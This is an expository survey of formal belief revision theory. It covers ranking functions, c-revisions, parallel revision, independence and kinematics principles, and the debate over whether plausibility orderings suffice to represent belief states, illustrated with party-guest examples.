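A world violates the rule "if A, then plausibly B" if A is true in it and B is false. It verifies the rule if both are true, and the rule does not apply to it if A is false. An agent accepts the rule when some verifying world is more plausible than every violating one.

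The κ-agent already believes that either Ann is staying away or Bob is coming, so it can accept this proposition with a penalty of 0. But to accept the rule that Bob will come if Ann does, it has to make *both* more plausible than *only Ann*. The smallest penalty that does this is 2, which moves *only Ann* from rank 2 to rank 4 and leaves the other worlds where they were. The agent still believes that neither guest is coming, but if it learned that Ann was coming, it would now expect Bob too. The λ-agent needs a penalty of at least 5 to accept the same rule.

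In *Inductive Reasoning, Conditionals, and Belief Dynamics*, Kern-Isberner and Spohn treat reasoning from a set of rules as a special case of revision. In the simplest version, the agent starts with every world at rank 0 and learns the rules together, so each world's rank is just a sum of penalties. In *Kinematics Principles for Inductive Reasoning from Conditional Belief Bases*, Hahn, Kern-Isberner and colleagues (2025) prove that every ranking function can arise in this way from some set of rules.

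Summing penalties helps keep an exception from spreading. Suppose we add the rule that birds normally have wings to the earlier rules that birds normally fly, that penguins are normally birds and that penguins normally do not fly. System-Z ranks a world by the most serious rule it violates. A world where a penguin is a flightless bird has rank 1 whether or not the penguin has wings, so the agent has no opinion on whether penguins have wings. For c-revision, penalties of 1 for each rule about birds and 2 for each rule about penguins satisfy the inequalities. The world then has rank 1 if the penguin has wings and rank 2 if it does not, so the agent concludes that penguins have wings.

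In this case, an agent could reach the same conclusion without ranks by counting the violated rules at each level of seriousness, as in Lehmann's lexicographic inference, which produces an ordering.

### Parallel revision

Delgrande and Jin (2012), in *Parallel Belief Revision*, start from the same distinction between a conjunction and a set of separate reports. They point out that if someone gives an agent a large body of knowledge as one long conjunction, and the first item turns out to be wrong, then under C2 the agent loses everything else as well.

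Under their central postulate, an agent that has learned a set of reports and then finds out that some are false must go on believing the others, provided this is logically consistent. They reject the version of C2 for sets, which contradicts this postulate. They also add a condition on orderings. Suppose one world makes true every report that a second world does and at least one more. If the first was at least as plausible as the second before the revision, it becomes strictly more plausible afterwards. This condition requires no numbers, but it does not constrain the order of *only Ann* and *only Bob*, since each makes true a report that the other makes false.

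Delgrande and Jin also define a revision rule for ranking functions that satisfies all their postulates. We can compare it with c-revision on three states: κ, λ and the earlier state in which each arrival is a reason for the other (*neither* 0, *only Bob* 2, *only Ann* 4, *both* 5). If c-revision uses the least penalties, then when the agent learns of both arrivals, the two methods put *both* at 0 and the worlds with one guest at 1, but they give *neither* different ranks.

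| Attitude to the two arrivals beforehand | Rank of *neither* after c-revision | Rank of *neither* after parallel revision |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (κ) | 2 | 2 |
| Each a reason against the other (λ) | 5 | 2 |
| Each a reason for the other | 1 | 2 |

In all three cases parallel revision makes the arrivals independent, although it would not do so from every starting state. The difference matters most in the last row. If Ann cancels there, an agent that used c-revision has no opinion about whether Bob will come, whereas one that used parallel revision still expects him. Delgrande and Jin say that one need not go on expecting Bob if he and Ann are a couple, but their postulate makes an exception only for logical inconsistency, not for couples.

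They could reply that an agent who thinks of the guests as a couple should treat the news as a single item. As soon as Ann cancels, that agent would go back to believing that Bob is staying away. That may be right for some couples, but the agent in the last row thinks only that each guest's arrival makes the other's somewhat more likely. Suspending judgement about Bob seems reasonable for such an agent, and neither way of dividing up the news produces that result.

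### Independence in an ordering

Two subjects may be independent only once a third is settled. Suppose an agent does not expect snow. It expects both guests if the weather stays clear and neither if it snows, with these ranks:

| | both | only Ann | only Bob | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Snow | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the agent hears that Ann is staying away, it begins to suspect snow and no longer has an opinion about Bob. If it already knows whether it is snowing, Ann's absence tells it nothing about him. For every combination of answers to the three questions, the ranks satisfy

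κ(weather, Ann, Bob) = κ(weather, Ann) + κ(weather, Bob) − κ(weather).

This is conditional independence for ranks, defined much as it is for probabilities. An ordering has no numbers to add, so *Conditional Independence for Iterated Belief Revision* (Kern-Isberner, Heyninck and Beierle, 2022) replaces the equation with a condition on comparisons. Once we fix the weather, the order of the possible answers about Bob must be the same whatever Ann does, and vice versa.

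Subjects that are independent in a ranking function are also independent in its ordering, because when the ranks add, Ann's contribution is the same on both sides of any comparison about Bob and cancels. The converse is false. For two yes-or-no questions with nothing held fixed, the condition for independence in an ordering is equivalent to the definition that Spohn had found too permissive, applied in both directions, so it counts the guests as independent in λ as well as in κ.

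Kern-Isberner and colleagues proved that independence in the ordering guarantees independence in the ranks if the relevant conditional ranks have no empty layers. The conditional ranks in λ do have empty layers. Given that Ann comes, Bob's absence has rank 0 and his presence has rank 4, and the three empty ranks between them make the guests dependent.

Spohn proved that conditional independence for ranks obeys the five graphoid axioms, which let one derive new independences from old ones. Kern-Isberner and colleagues proved two of these axioms for orderings, along with a weakened form of a third, and left open whether all five hold. A counterexample with eight worlds shows that they do not.

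The law that fails is called contraction (it has nothing to do with giving up beliefs). Suppose Bob's plans are independent of Ann's, and also independent of the weather once we know Ann's. The law says that Bob's plans are then independent of Ann's plans and the weather taken together. Now take an ordering in which every world without Bob is more plausible than every world with him:

- Without Bob, the order is *neither Ann nor snow, Ann only, snow only, Ann and snow*.
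- With Bob, the order is *neither Ann nor snow, snow only, Ann only, Ann and snow*.

Both assumptions hold, since Ann's absence is more plausible than her presence whatever Bob does, and clear weather is more plausible than snow whatever Ann and Bob do. Yet what Bob does determines whether *Ann only* comes before *snow only*. This could not happen with ranks, because the two assumptions would fix the distances, and the distances determine which case comes first.

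Ideally, a revision also keeps independent subjects independent when the new information concerns only one of them. Kern-Isberner and colleagues proved that c-revisions of ranks by a single proposition do this, including when the independence is conditional on a third subject. Only some rules for orderings do. When an agent with the party ordering learns that Ann is coming, lexicographic revision gives *only Ann, both, neither, only Bob*, in which the guests are still independent. Natural and restrained revision give *only Ann, neither, only Bob, both*, in which they are not, because the agent now expects Ann to come if Bob stays away but not if he comes.

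The first ordering suits an agent in state κ, and the second suits an agent in state λ, who never took the guests to be independent. A postulate that preserves independence in the ordering will therefore preserve some independences the agent never believed in.

Kern-Isberner and colleagues suggest using ranks to revise orderings. The agent picks a ranking function that fits its ordering and makes the subjects independent, applies a c-revision, and keeps only the resulting ordering. This works whenever a suitable ranking function exists.

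Even with ranks, independence depends on which questions we use to describe the worlds. Haldimann and Beierle (2022), in *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders*, describe two programs on a computer that usually both have internet access or both lack it. Suppose the worlds where both or neither have access have rank 0, and the worlds where only one does have rank 1. Learning that the first program has access is then a reason to expect that the second does too. But if we instead ask whether the first program has access and whether exactly one of them does, the two questions are independent under the same ranks. Haldimann and Beierle call such a change of questions a model transformation, and they use it to find independent parts that are not apparent in the original description.

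### Separate cases

Some news concerns only what happens in a particular case, such as a rule about what Bob will do if Ann comes. Richard Jeffrey's rule, known as probability kinematics, leaves the probabilities conditional on each case unchanged when only the probabilities of the cases change. Sezgin and Kern-Isberner's *Generalized Ranking Kinematics for Iterated Belief Revision* applies this idea to ranks and extends it to sets of rules.

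Suppose the cases exclude one another and cover all the possibilities, and every rule the agent learns applies within just one of them. The agent may also learn that one of certain cases holds. The kinematics principle then makes two demands:

- Learning which cases hold leaves the agent's beliefs conditional on each case unchanged.
- Beliefs conditional on a case change only in response to the rules for that case, and in the same way as if the agent had considered that case alone.

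For example, suppose the κ-agent learns both that Ann is coming and the rule that Bob will come if she does. The least penalties are 4 for Ann's absence and 2 for violating the rule, and the new ranks are *both* 0, *neither* 1, *only Ann* 1 and *only Bob* 2. Given that Ann stays away, the agent still disbelieves with rank 1 that Bob will come. Given that she comes, *both* is one rank lower than *only Ann*, as it was when the agent learned only the rule.

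Not every c-revision behaves like this. If the agent chose a penalty of 2 when it learned the rule alone but 5 when it also heard that Ann was coming, the revision would violate the second demand. Hahn and colleagues report that c-revisions satisfy the principle if the agent chooses the same penalties for equivalent parts of a problem.

Kern-Isberner, Sezgin and Beierle (2022), in *A kinematics principle for iterated revision*, state a version of the principle for orderings. Conditionalizing an ordering on a case means keeping the worlds in that case, in their existing order, and ignoring the rest. The first demand then follows from C1 and C2, because each case lies wholly inside or wholly outside the proposition learned. The second demand goes beyond the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, which do not cover rules.

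Kern-Isberner, Sezgin and Beierle adapted c-revisions to orderings and showed that the principle can be met at least in special situations. Chandler and Booth had extended natural, restrained and lexicographic revision to accept rules as input, and Hahn and colleagues report that the extended versions also satisfy the principle. Kinematics is thus easier to achieve without numbers than independence is, because it never requires comparing a distance in one case with a distance in another.

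### Choosing the penalties

The inequalities set only lower limits on the penalties. When the κ-agent learns of both arrivals, penalties of 2 + m for Ann and 1 + n for Bob satisfy them for any positive m and n. The agent then believes in Ann's arrival with firmness m and in Bob's with firmness n, so choosing the penalties here amounts to choosing how firmly the agent holds each belief.

The obvious policy is to keep the penalties as small as possible, but there can be more than one way to do this. Suppose the κ-agent learns that Ann is coming and, as a separate report, that at least one of the two guests is. The second report follows from the first, but it may have come from someone else. Penalties of 3 and 0 satisfy the inequalities, as do 2 and 1. The agent cannot reduce one penalty in either pair without increasing the other.

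| Penalties (Ann, at least one) | only Ann | both | neither | only Bob | Belief if Ann then cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Bob is not coming |
| 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no opinion about Bob |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Bob is coming |

The last row uses a larger second penalty than necessary. It gives the result that Delgrande and Jin's postulate requires, since after Ann cancels, the agent still believes that at least one guest is coming. With c-revision, the agent's later beliefs depend on the choice of penalties, which neither its old ranks nor the content of the reports determines.

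Beierle and Kern-Isberner (2021), in *Selection Strategies for Inductive Reasoning From Conditional Belief Bases*, make this choice explicit with a selection strategy, a function that assigns a particular solution of the inequalities to each pair of a ranking function and a set of inputs. One can then impose postulates on the strategy. For example, the kinematics principle requires the same penalties for equivalent parts of a problem.

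Kern-Isberner, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Principles for Revising Ranking Functions*, looked for such postulates in Chandler and Booth's condition on irrelevant alternatives. Their version for ranks compares distances as well as order. If two worlds are equally far apart in two states, and the news in each state bears on them in the same way, they must still be equally far apart after both revisions. As in the original condition, the most plausible worlds in which the news is true are exempt.

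C-revisions with the least penalties violate this even when the agent starts from the same state both times. The report that Ann is coming and the report that Bob is coming are each true in *both* and false in *neither*. If the κ-agent learns only that Ann is coming, the least penalty is 3, and *both* and *neither* end up at rank 1. If it learns only that Bob is coming, the least penalty is 2, and *both* ends up at rank 2 and *neither* at rank 1.

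Kern-Isberner and colleagues proved that a c-revision satisfies the postulate for a single starting state only if it uses the same penalty for every proposition and that penalty exceeds the highest rank in the state. For κ, the penalty would have to be at least 4, and any such penalty produces the lexicographic ordering. Ranks have no upper limit, so one penalty can satisfy the postulate for all starting states only if it is infinite. The agent would then treat every report as certain.

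Because these results are so restrictive, the same paper proposes a weaker postulate called Equality of Relative Impact. It measures the rank of each world from the best world on the same side of the news. A c-revision by a single proposition satisfies this postulate if and only if the penalty is always

η = κ(A) − κ(not-A) + c,

where c is a constant of at least 1. By the earlier formula for firmness, c is simply how firmly the agent believes A afterwards. The postulate therefore singles out Spohn's shift with one fixed firmness for all news, which Spohn himself had rejected. It is more plausible if all the news comes from equally reliable sources.

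Even then, the formula gives a negative penalty when the agent already believes A more firmly than c, and the paper's definition of a selection strategy doesn't allow negative penalties. Suppose c is 1 and someone tells the κ-agent that Ann is not coming, which it already believes with firmness 2. The penalty is −1, and if we allow it, the confirmation makes the agent less sure that Ann is not coming. Darwiche and Pearl's rank-based rule, which is a c-revision with a penalty of κ(A) + 1, avoids this. It agrees with the formula for c = 1 when the agent does not yet believe A, and otherwise makes the belief firmer by 1.

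Kern-Isberner and colleagues extend the weaker postulate to revision by a single rule, where the penalty depends in the same way on the best worlds that verify the rule and the best worlds that violate it. They do not extend it to sets of inputs, so the postulate does not determine which row of the last table the agent should choose.

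## Whether an ordering is enough to represent a state of belief (from 2017)

C-revision, like Spohn's shift, treats κ and λ as different states of belief. Much of the research on repeated revision instead assumes the reductionist thesis, that a state of belief is just a plausibility ordering. An agent's responses to every possible single report determine its ordering. If the thesis is true, those responses also determine what the agent would believe after any series of reports.

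In 2017, Booth and Chandler, in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision*, gave what they believed was the first explicit statement and criticism of the thesis, although natural, restrained and lexicographic revision all presuppose it. They separated two versions, which we can call local and global:

- Local: if two agents would respond alike to every single report about A and B, such as "A", "A or B" or "B but not A", they have the same beliefs after learning A and then B.
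- Global: if two agents would respond alike to every single report on any subject, they have the same beliefs after learning A and then B.

The local thesis implies the global one, but not the other way round. The global thesis is the one that identifies states with orderings. It is stated for only two reports but extends to any number. If two agents with the same ordering always agree after a second report, they must still share an ordering after the first, so the same reasoning applies to the third report and all later ones.

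### What Darwiche and Pearl's theorem proves

Much of reductionism's appeal comes from a theorem in Darwiche and Pearl's 1997 paper. The theorem extends Katsuno and Mendelzon's result from sets of beliefs to epistemic states. A rule for revising epistemic states satisfies the AGM postulates if and only if we can assign each state an ordering that determines the agent's present beliefs and its beliefs after the next report.

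Konieczny (2023), in *On Epistemic Spaces for Iterated Belief Revision*, remarks that a theorem of this kind can make people think that epistemic states are orderings. Borges and Pino Pérez (2019), in *Belief revision and 3-valued logics*, for instance, call the total preorder the "paradigm" of Darwiche and Pearl's epistemic state. But the theorem only gives every state an ordering, and different states can have the same one. κ and λ do, and both satisfy the theorem because it concerns only what an agent believes after the next report.

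### Guests who dislike each other

Booth and Chandler first worked out how much freedom the AGM and DP postulates leave. Suppose an agent learns A and then B. There are three possibilities:

- If it still believes A, it has the beliefs it would have had after learning "A and B" in one message.
- If it now disbelieves A, it has the beliefs it would have had after learning B alone.
- If it has no opinion about A, it believes only what those two sets of beliefs have in common.

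The agent's responses to single reports determine what it would believe in each case, but not always which case applies. When the λ-agent learns that Ann is coming and then that Bob is coming, any of the three cases can apply, depending on how firmly it accepts the news about Ann.

Booth and Chandler's main counterexample also involves a party. Someone expects neither Pam nor Sam to attend, because the venue is far out of town. If they learned that one of them was coming, they would still expect the other to stay away, because the venue would be just as far. If they learned that at least one was coming, they would have no opinion on which. These responses determine the ordering of the four worlds, with *neither* first, *only Pam* and *only Sam* tied for second, and *both* last.

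In one version of the story, the person also believes that Pam and Sam dislike each other and are unlikely to go to the same party; in the other, the person believes that they have never met. The person then learns that Pam is coming and, later, that Sam is coming. If Pam and Sam are strangers, the news about Sam is irrelevant to whether Pam will come, so the person should expect both. If they dislike each other, the person may reasonably conclude that Pam has made other plans. The responses to single reports about Pam and Sam are the same in both versions, but the responses to the two reports in sequence can differ, so the local thesis is false.

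Booth and Chandler trace the difference to whether the person takes Sam's coming as a reason to believe that Pam will not. Spohn had also used reasons to distinguish states with the same ordering, but Booth and Chandler's argument does not assume that beliefs have numerical strengths, so it avoids the objection that the example of κ and λ begs the question.

A second pair of cases is less convincing. The person believes the party has been cancelled and so expects neither guest. On learning that Pam is coming, the person realizes that the party must be on and has no opinion about Sam. Booth and Chandler argue that if Pam and Sam sometimes avoid each other, the person may then stop believing that Pam is coming on learning that Sam is. But the news about Sam is compatible with everything the person believes at that point, and the AGM postulates forbid giving up a belief in response to compatible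 news. A reductionist who accepts those postulates can therefore reject the case. The distant-venue example does not have this problem.

### Can a richer description save the thesis?

A reductionist can give up the local thesis and keep the global one. The two versions of the story differ in whether the person believes that Pam and Sam get on. If we describe the worlds in enough detail to include whether they do, the person's ordering of worlds will differ too.

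Adding the weather to the example of the party with Ann and Bob shows that this reply can work. Suppose both agents give rank 0 to no snow, 1 to light snow, 2 to moderate snow and 3 to heavy snow, and consider the weather independent of the guests. In κ, the world in which both guests come and there is no snow is then exactly as plausible as the one in which neither comes and there is heavy snow. In λ, the first world is less plausible than the second, so the two agents order these more detailed worlds differently. Neither state has any empty layers left, so numbering the layers from 0 recovers the original ranks. A rule that used only the ordering could now give the two agents different conclusions about Ann.

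Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision cannot use this, because all three satisfy the local thesis. A rule that does use it would, oddly, make an agent's conclusions about Ann and Bob depend on whether the agent had opinions about snow.

Booth and Chandler reply by imagining an agent whose concepts are limited to the two guests, so it has no beliefs about friendships or anything else that could distinguish the two cases. They think the agent could still rationally treat one guest's arrival as a reason against the other's, or treat the two as unrelated. If only one of these attitudes were rational, they ask, "which one would it be and why?" A reductionist could restrict the global thesis to agents with more concepts, but orderings would then represent some agents and richer structures others. Booth and Chandler find this lack of unity unattractive.

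They also suggest a more general principle. If we hold fixed how someone would respond to single reports about Pam and Sam, their responses to single reports on other subjects should not restrict what they may believe after learning about Pam and then Sam. Together with the failure of the local thesis, this principle refutes the global thesis. But reductionists have little reason to accept the principle, since their reply depends on other subjects being relevant. The example of the agent with only two concepts is a better argument, because reductionists have to explain why one of the agent's attitudes would be irrational.

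### Intervals instead of numbers

If an ordering contains too little information, structures other than ranks can replace it. *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Booth and Chandler, 2018) uses a structure called a proper ordinal interval assignment, which Booth and Thomas Meyer had developed for agents that do not always accept what they are told.

Each world w has two points, w⁺ and w⁻, and the agent orders all these points from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. Two conditions apply:

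- w⁺ is always more plausible than w⁻.
- The ⁺ points of any two worlds are in the same order as their ⁻ points.

The order of the ⁺ points is the agent's present plausibility ordering. When the agent learns A, each A-world takes its ⁺ point and every other world takes its ⁻ point, and the order of these points is the new plausibility ordering. The interval between a world's two points shows how far the world falls when the agent learns something false in that world. Only the order of the points matters, so the intervals have no numerical lengths.

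The table shows two states that both have the ordering *neither, only Bob, only Ann, both*.

| State | Points, from most to least plausible | Ordering after "Ann is coming" |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles κ | neither⁺, only Bob⁺, only Ann⁺, both⁺, neither⁻, only Bob⁻, only Ann⁻, both⁻ | only Ann, both, neither, only Bob |
| Resembles λ | neither⁺, only Bob⁺, only Ann⁺, neither⁻, only Bob⁻, both⁺, only Ann⁻, both⁻ | only Ann, neither, only Bob, both |

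If the agents then learn that Bob is coming, the first expects both guests and the second expects only Bob, as in the calculation with ranks.

Comparing points does not always make the agent believe the news. If the second agent hears that both guests are coming, *neither*⁻ is still ahead of *both*⁺. Booth and Chandler therefore add a step of natural revision, which here brings *both* to the front. The resulting family of rules includes lexicographic revision, where every ⁺ point comes before every ⁻ point, as in the first row. It also includes restrained revision, where the intervals of two worlds overlap only if the worlds are tied. Natural revision itself is not in the family, because it would require w⁺ and w⁻ to coincide.

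Using the same intervals for all news also restricts how an agent's responses to different reports may be related. In Booth and Meyer's original setting, if an agent that learned A and then B would not believe A afterwards, no other first report could leave it believing A after B. Booth and Chandler found this too strong for agents that always accept the news, and weakened the restriction so that it does not apply to cases like the following. Suppose we learn that a woman is a professional archer and then that she missed a target at five yards. We may conclude that she is not a professional. But if we had first learned that she is a professional archer who is not wearing her glasses, we could still believe that she is a professional.

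The theory does not specify what the intervals become after a revision. They determine the ordering after the first report, and so the agent's beliefs after the second, but not its beliefs after the third. Spohn had found the same problem in the theory of single revision, where it arises one report earlier. Booth and Chandler leave it for future work. Spohn's shift avoids it because it always produces another ranking function.

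### A rule that learns from a false report

Booth and Chandler appeal to what a rational person might believe. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams gave a formal argument in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl’s Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (2019), where they proved that some rules that satisfy the AGM and DP postulates become impossible if each ordering corresponds to exactly one state.

They compare rules by whether one can simulate another. To simulate a rule on a larger set of states, a rule on orderings needs a starting ordering for each of those states, from which every series of reports leads to the same beliefs. Their proof uses eight worlds and a rule for which two states share an ordering but respond differently to the same news. Four worlds are enough to show the idea:

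| Report | New ordering |
|---|---|
| (start) | neither, only Bob, only Ann, both |
| Ann is coming | only Ann, both, neither, only Bob |
| Ann is not coming | neither, only Bob, only Ann, both |
| Ann is coming | only Ann, neither, only Bob, both |

Each step satisfies the DP postulates and Independence. After the second report, the agent has its original ordering again, but it responds differently when it hears once more that Ann is coming. If it then learns that Bob is coming, it concludes that only Bob is coming. If it had learned about Bob right after the first report, it would have expected both guests. A rule that receives only an ordering and a report cannot do this, because it must respond the same way both times.

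The agent trusted the first report about Ann, found that it was false, and was understandably more cautious when it heard the same thing again. An ordering cannot record that experience unless the worlds themselves describe the agent's sources.

Aravanis and colleagues conclude that an ordering is not enough to represent a belief state. Their theorem shows this only for someone who wants to allow every rule that the postulates allow. A reductionist could reply that the postulates are too permissive, which the theorem alone does not rule out, but would then have to explain what is wrong with becoming more cautious after a false report.

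### Counting states

Nicolas Schwind, Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez use epistemic spaces to study how much more an agent needs if orderings are not enough. An epistemic space is a set of states together with a function that gives the agent's beliefs in each state. The set of all orderings is one such space and the set of all ranking functions is another, but the states can be anything.

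Two states are strongly equivalent under a rule if they return the same beliefs after every series of reports. If we judge states only by the beliefs they return, whether κ and λ are really two states depends on the rule. Although natural revision can be defined on ranking functions, κ and λ are strongly equivalent under it. Under a rule that lowers the rank of every A-world by 1 relative to the others, no two ranking functions are strongly equivalent.

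A space realizes a rule if some rule on that space behaves in exactly the same way. Sauerwald and Thimm studied this notion for single changes of belief in *The Realizability of Revision and Contraction Operators in Epistemic Spaces* (2024). They pointed out that one has to check all changes in all available states together, because the changes may interfere with one another.

Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2022), in *On the Representation of Darwiche and Pearl’s Epistemic States for Iterated Belief Revision*, had already shown that neither orderings nor ranking functions can realize every rule that satisfies the DP postulates, because some rules need uncountably many states. For example, suppose a state consists of an ordering and an infinite sequence of ones and zeros. At each report the agent uses lexicographic revision if the next digit is 1 and natural revision if it is 0, then deletes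 that digit. This rule satisfies the DP postulates because both of its components do. But there are uncountably many sequences and, with finitely many worlds, only countably many ranking functions.

In 2026, Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez showed in *Expressiveness of Epistemic Spaces for Iterated Belief Change Operators* that spaces can be compared by counting states. For each set of worlds that an agent might leave open, we count the states in which the agent leaves open exactly those worlds. As long as the first space has no more states than there are real numbers, a second space can realize every rule on the first if and only if it has at least as many states for each set. This gives a strict hierarchy, which the table illustrates for the party.

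| What a state is | States in which the agent believes that neither guest is coming | States with no opinions |
|---|---|---|
| An ordering without ties | 6 | 0 |
| An ordering | 13 | 1 |
| A ranking function | countably many | 1 |
| A free ranking function, in which the lowest rank need not be 0 | countably many | countably many |
| An ordering with an infinite sequence of ones and zeros | uncountably many | uncountably many |

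Schwind and colleagues then determined how expressive a space must be to realize all the rules that satisfy the DP postulates and respond in the same way to equivalent sentences throughout a series of reports.

- To realize all these rules, a space must be at least as expressive as orderings with infinite sequences. That space can in fact realize every rule for changing beliefs repeatedly, whether or not it satisfies the postulates.
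- Now suppose that every state can arise by finitely many reports from a state with no opinions, and that all states with no opinions are strongly equivalent. Ranking functions can then realize all the rules, and no less expressive space can.
- If an agent may lose all its opinions and still respond differently from the way it did at the start, free ranking functions are exactly enough.
- Orderings are exactly enough for the rules that they can realize, which include natural, restrained and lexicographic revision.

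The same thresholds hold for a wider class of rules that includes improvement.

The second result depends on there being only countably many finite series of reports, which follows because finitely many worlds give only finitely many propositions. An agent that starts with no opinions can therefore reach only countably many states, and there are enough ranking functions to represent them. Assuming that the agent starts with no opinions seems reasonable if all its opinions come from reports, but this excludes an agent that starts with opinions it could not have got from any report.

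Konieczny adds that an agent of this kind can arrive at ranks without receiving a number. Suppose all four worlds start at rank 0, and each report has a weight of 1 under Shenoy's rule. An agent that hears once that Bob is not coming and twice that Ann is not coming ends up in κ. If it also hears three times that they are not both coming, it ends up in λ, so the two states differ only by those three reports. This partly answers the complaint that ranks require numbers nobody can supply, although the agent must still decide that each report counts for one unit.

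These theorems show that an agent may need more information than an ordering contains, but not that this information must consist of distances. Realizing a rule requires only enough states, so the ranking functions can serve as mere labels, without anything being added or subtracted. An ordering paired with a whole number, such as the number of reports the agent has received, gives a space at least as expressive as the ranking functions. By the same criterion, Booth and Chandler's intervals fall strictly between orderings and ranking functions if we treat each assignment as a state, because there are more assignments than orderings but only finitely many. The theorems also do not show that Spohn's shift can produce every permissible rule, and Aravanis proved in 2025 that it cannot.

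### Belief algebras

Another alternative to an ordering of worlds is a belief algebra, which compares sets of worlds. Meng, Kou and Li introduced belief algebras in *Belief Revision with General Epistemic States* in 2015. They observed that an ordering captures an agent's beliefs and conditional beliefs only indirectly. In a belief algebra, the agent may prefer one set of worlds to another that does not overlap it, but need not have a preference between every two sets.

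For example, an agent may believe that Ann is not coming, and so prefer the set of *neither* and *only Bob* to the set of *only Ann* and *both*, without preferring any single world to another. An ordering cannot represent this, because it can represent the belief about Ann only if it ranks at least one of *neither* and *only Bob* ahead of both *only Ann* and *both*.

Total preorders correspond one-to-one to the belief algebras that a complete ordering of worlds generates. In *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras*, Meng, Long and colleagues (2025) represent both the agent's state and the new evidence by belief algebras and prove that their postulates determine a single result for each revision. They want this for practical reasons. For example, if several agents jointly manage a city's traffic and start with the same beliefs, they should still have the same beliefs after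 receiving the same information.

Belief algebras are more general than orderings because they allow an agent to have fewer preferences, but they do not add distances between worlds. κ and λ have the same ordering and therefore the same belief algebra, so the agents must end up with the same beliefs after receiving the same evidence. For these agents, the approach is as reductionist as one based on orderings.

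### What remains of the case for orderings

The best defence of orderings is that they are simple and often sufficient, and that people find comparisons easier to judge than distances. The four worlds in the party example have only 75 orderings but infinitely many ranking functions. Konieczny, who argues against identifying belief states with orderings, still considers the rules that work on orderings interesting and useful for many applications.

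None of the results since 2017 undermine this reason for using orderings in a model. An ordering contains everything needed for a single revision. For repeated revisions, a rule such as lexicographic revision is still a reasonable choice if the designer is content for the agent to respond in the same way whenever it has the same ordering and receives the same news.

But neither simplicity nor Darwiche and Pearl's theorem shows that a state of belief is only an ordering. A reductionist must hold either that the person who thinks the guests are strangers and the person who thinks they dislike each other could never share an ordering, however few other opinions they had, or that one of them would be irrational if they did. Booth and Chandler asked which person would be irrational, and we cannot answer that by arguing that orderings are convenient models.

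## Translating between ranks and orderings (2024 and 2025)

An agent has to choose ranks for an ordering before revising it with c-revision. Many ranking functions fit the same ordering, and the result may depend on which one the agent chooses.

The opposite question is whether, for a rule that already works on orderings, there are ranks from which Spohn's shift would always lead to the same beliefs. If there are, an agent following the rule behaves as if it had distances between worlds, although the rule doesn't use them.

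### Choosing ranks for an ordering

Every ranking function determines exactly one ordering, but an ordering with at least two layers fits infinitely many ranking functions. In their 2024 paper on empty layers, Kern-Isberner and colleagues use the ranking function with the lowest possible ranks, which numbers the layers 0, 1, 2 and so on without gaps. For the party ordering, this is κ, so translating either κ or λ into an ordering and back gives κ. An agent that starts with λ expects Ann and Bob to avoid each other, but after the translation it treats them as independent.

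Kern-Isberner and colleagues introduced revision equivalence to find out when the choice of ranks makes no difference. Two ranking functions are revision-equivalent under a given revision rule if revising both by the same proposition, whatever it is, leaves them with the same ordering. A stronger version requires the same when the agent learns a conditional of the form "if A, then plausibly B".

κ and λ are not revision-equivalent under c-revision with the least penalties. To learn that Ann is coming, the agent needs a penalty of 3 in both states. In κ this puts *only Ann* at 0, *both* and *neither* at 1, and *only Bob* at 2. In λ, *both* ends up at 4, behind all the others.

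Kern-Isberner and colleagues proved that revision equivalence is very rare if the agent is free to choose its penalties. They considered c-revisions that leave the ranks unchanged when the agent already accepts the new information. Two different ranking functions can satisfy the stronger version of equivalence under all such revisions only if both have exactly two layers, the layers are the same in each, and the first contains a single world. Only four of the 75 orderings of four worlds have this form.

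In one of these four, the agent believes that neither guest is coming and finds the other three possibilities equally implausible. Suppose these three have rank r, and the agent learns that Ann is coming. The penalty η for her absence must be greater than r. *Only Ann* and *both* drop to 0, *neither* rises to η − r, and *only Bob* rises to η. The new ordering is the same for every r and every permitted η.

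This fails if the first layer contains a second world. Suppose *neither* and *only Bob* are both at rank 0, *only Ann* is at rank r, and the agent learns that Bob is not coming. *Neither* stays at 0, *only Ann* stays at r, and *only Bob* rises to the penalty η, which can be any positive number. If η is r, *only Ann* and *only Bob* tie, and if η is r + 1, *only Bob* falls behind *only Ann*. An agent could choose the first penalty for one ranking function and the second for another with the same ordering.

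The theorem is so restrictive partly because it requires the two functions to agree even if the agent chooses its penalties for each in unrelated ways. A more favourable result is possible if we restrict that choice.

### Doubling the ranks

Kern-Isberner and colleagues therefore looked at ranking functions that differ only by a multiplier, which they call linearly equivalent. For example, 2κ doubles every rank in κ. The same news can change these two functions differently, even though we could regard them as one state in two different units, since ranks are measurable only up to a choice of unit. We can see the difference by applying Spohn's shift to the report that Ann is coming.

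| World | κ | κ after Ann, firmness 2 | 2κ | 2κ after Ann, firmness 2 | 2κ after Ann, firmness 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| only Bob | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| only Ann | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

With firmness 2, *both* is more plausible than *neither* if the agent started from κ, but the two are tied if it started from 2κ. If a friend later remarks that Ann never goes anywhere without Bob, which eliminates *only Ann*, the agent that started from κ concludes that both guests are coming, while the one that started from 2κ cannot decide between *both* and *neither*.

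The discrepancy arises because firmness is also a distance. If we double the ranks but leave the firmness at 2, the agent accepts the news only half as firmly relative to its other beliefs. With firmness 4, the resulting ranks are twice those in the κ column, so the orderings agree again.

The same holds for c-revision by any consistent set of propositions and rules. If the agent multiplies its penalties by the same factor as its ranks, the revised ranks are also multiplied by that factor. This is because each world's total of old rank and penalties is multiplied by the factor, and so is the smallest total, which is subtracted from every world's total to give the new ranks.

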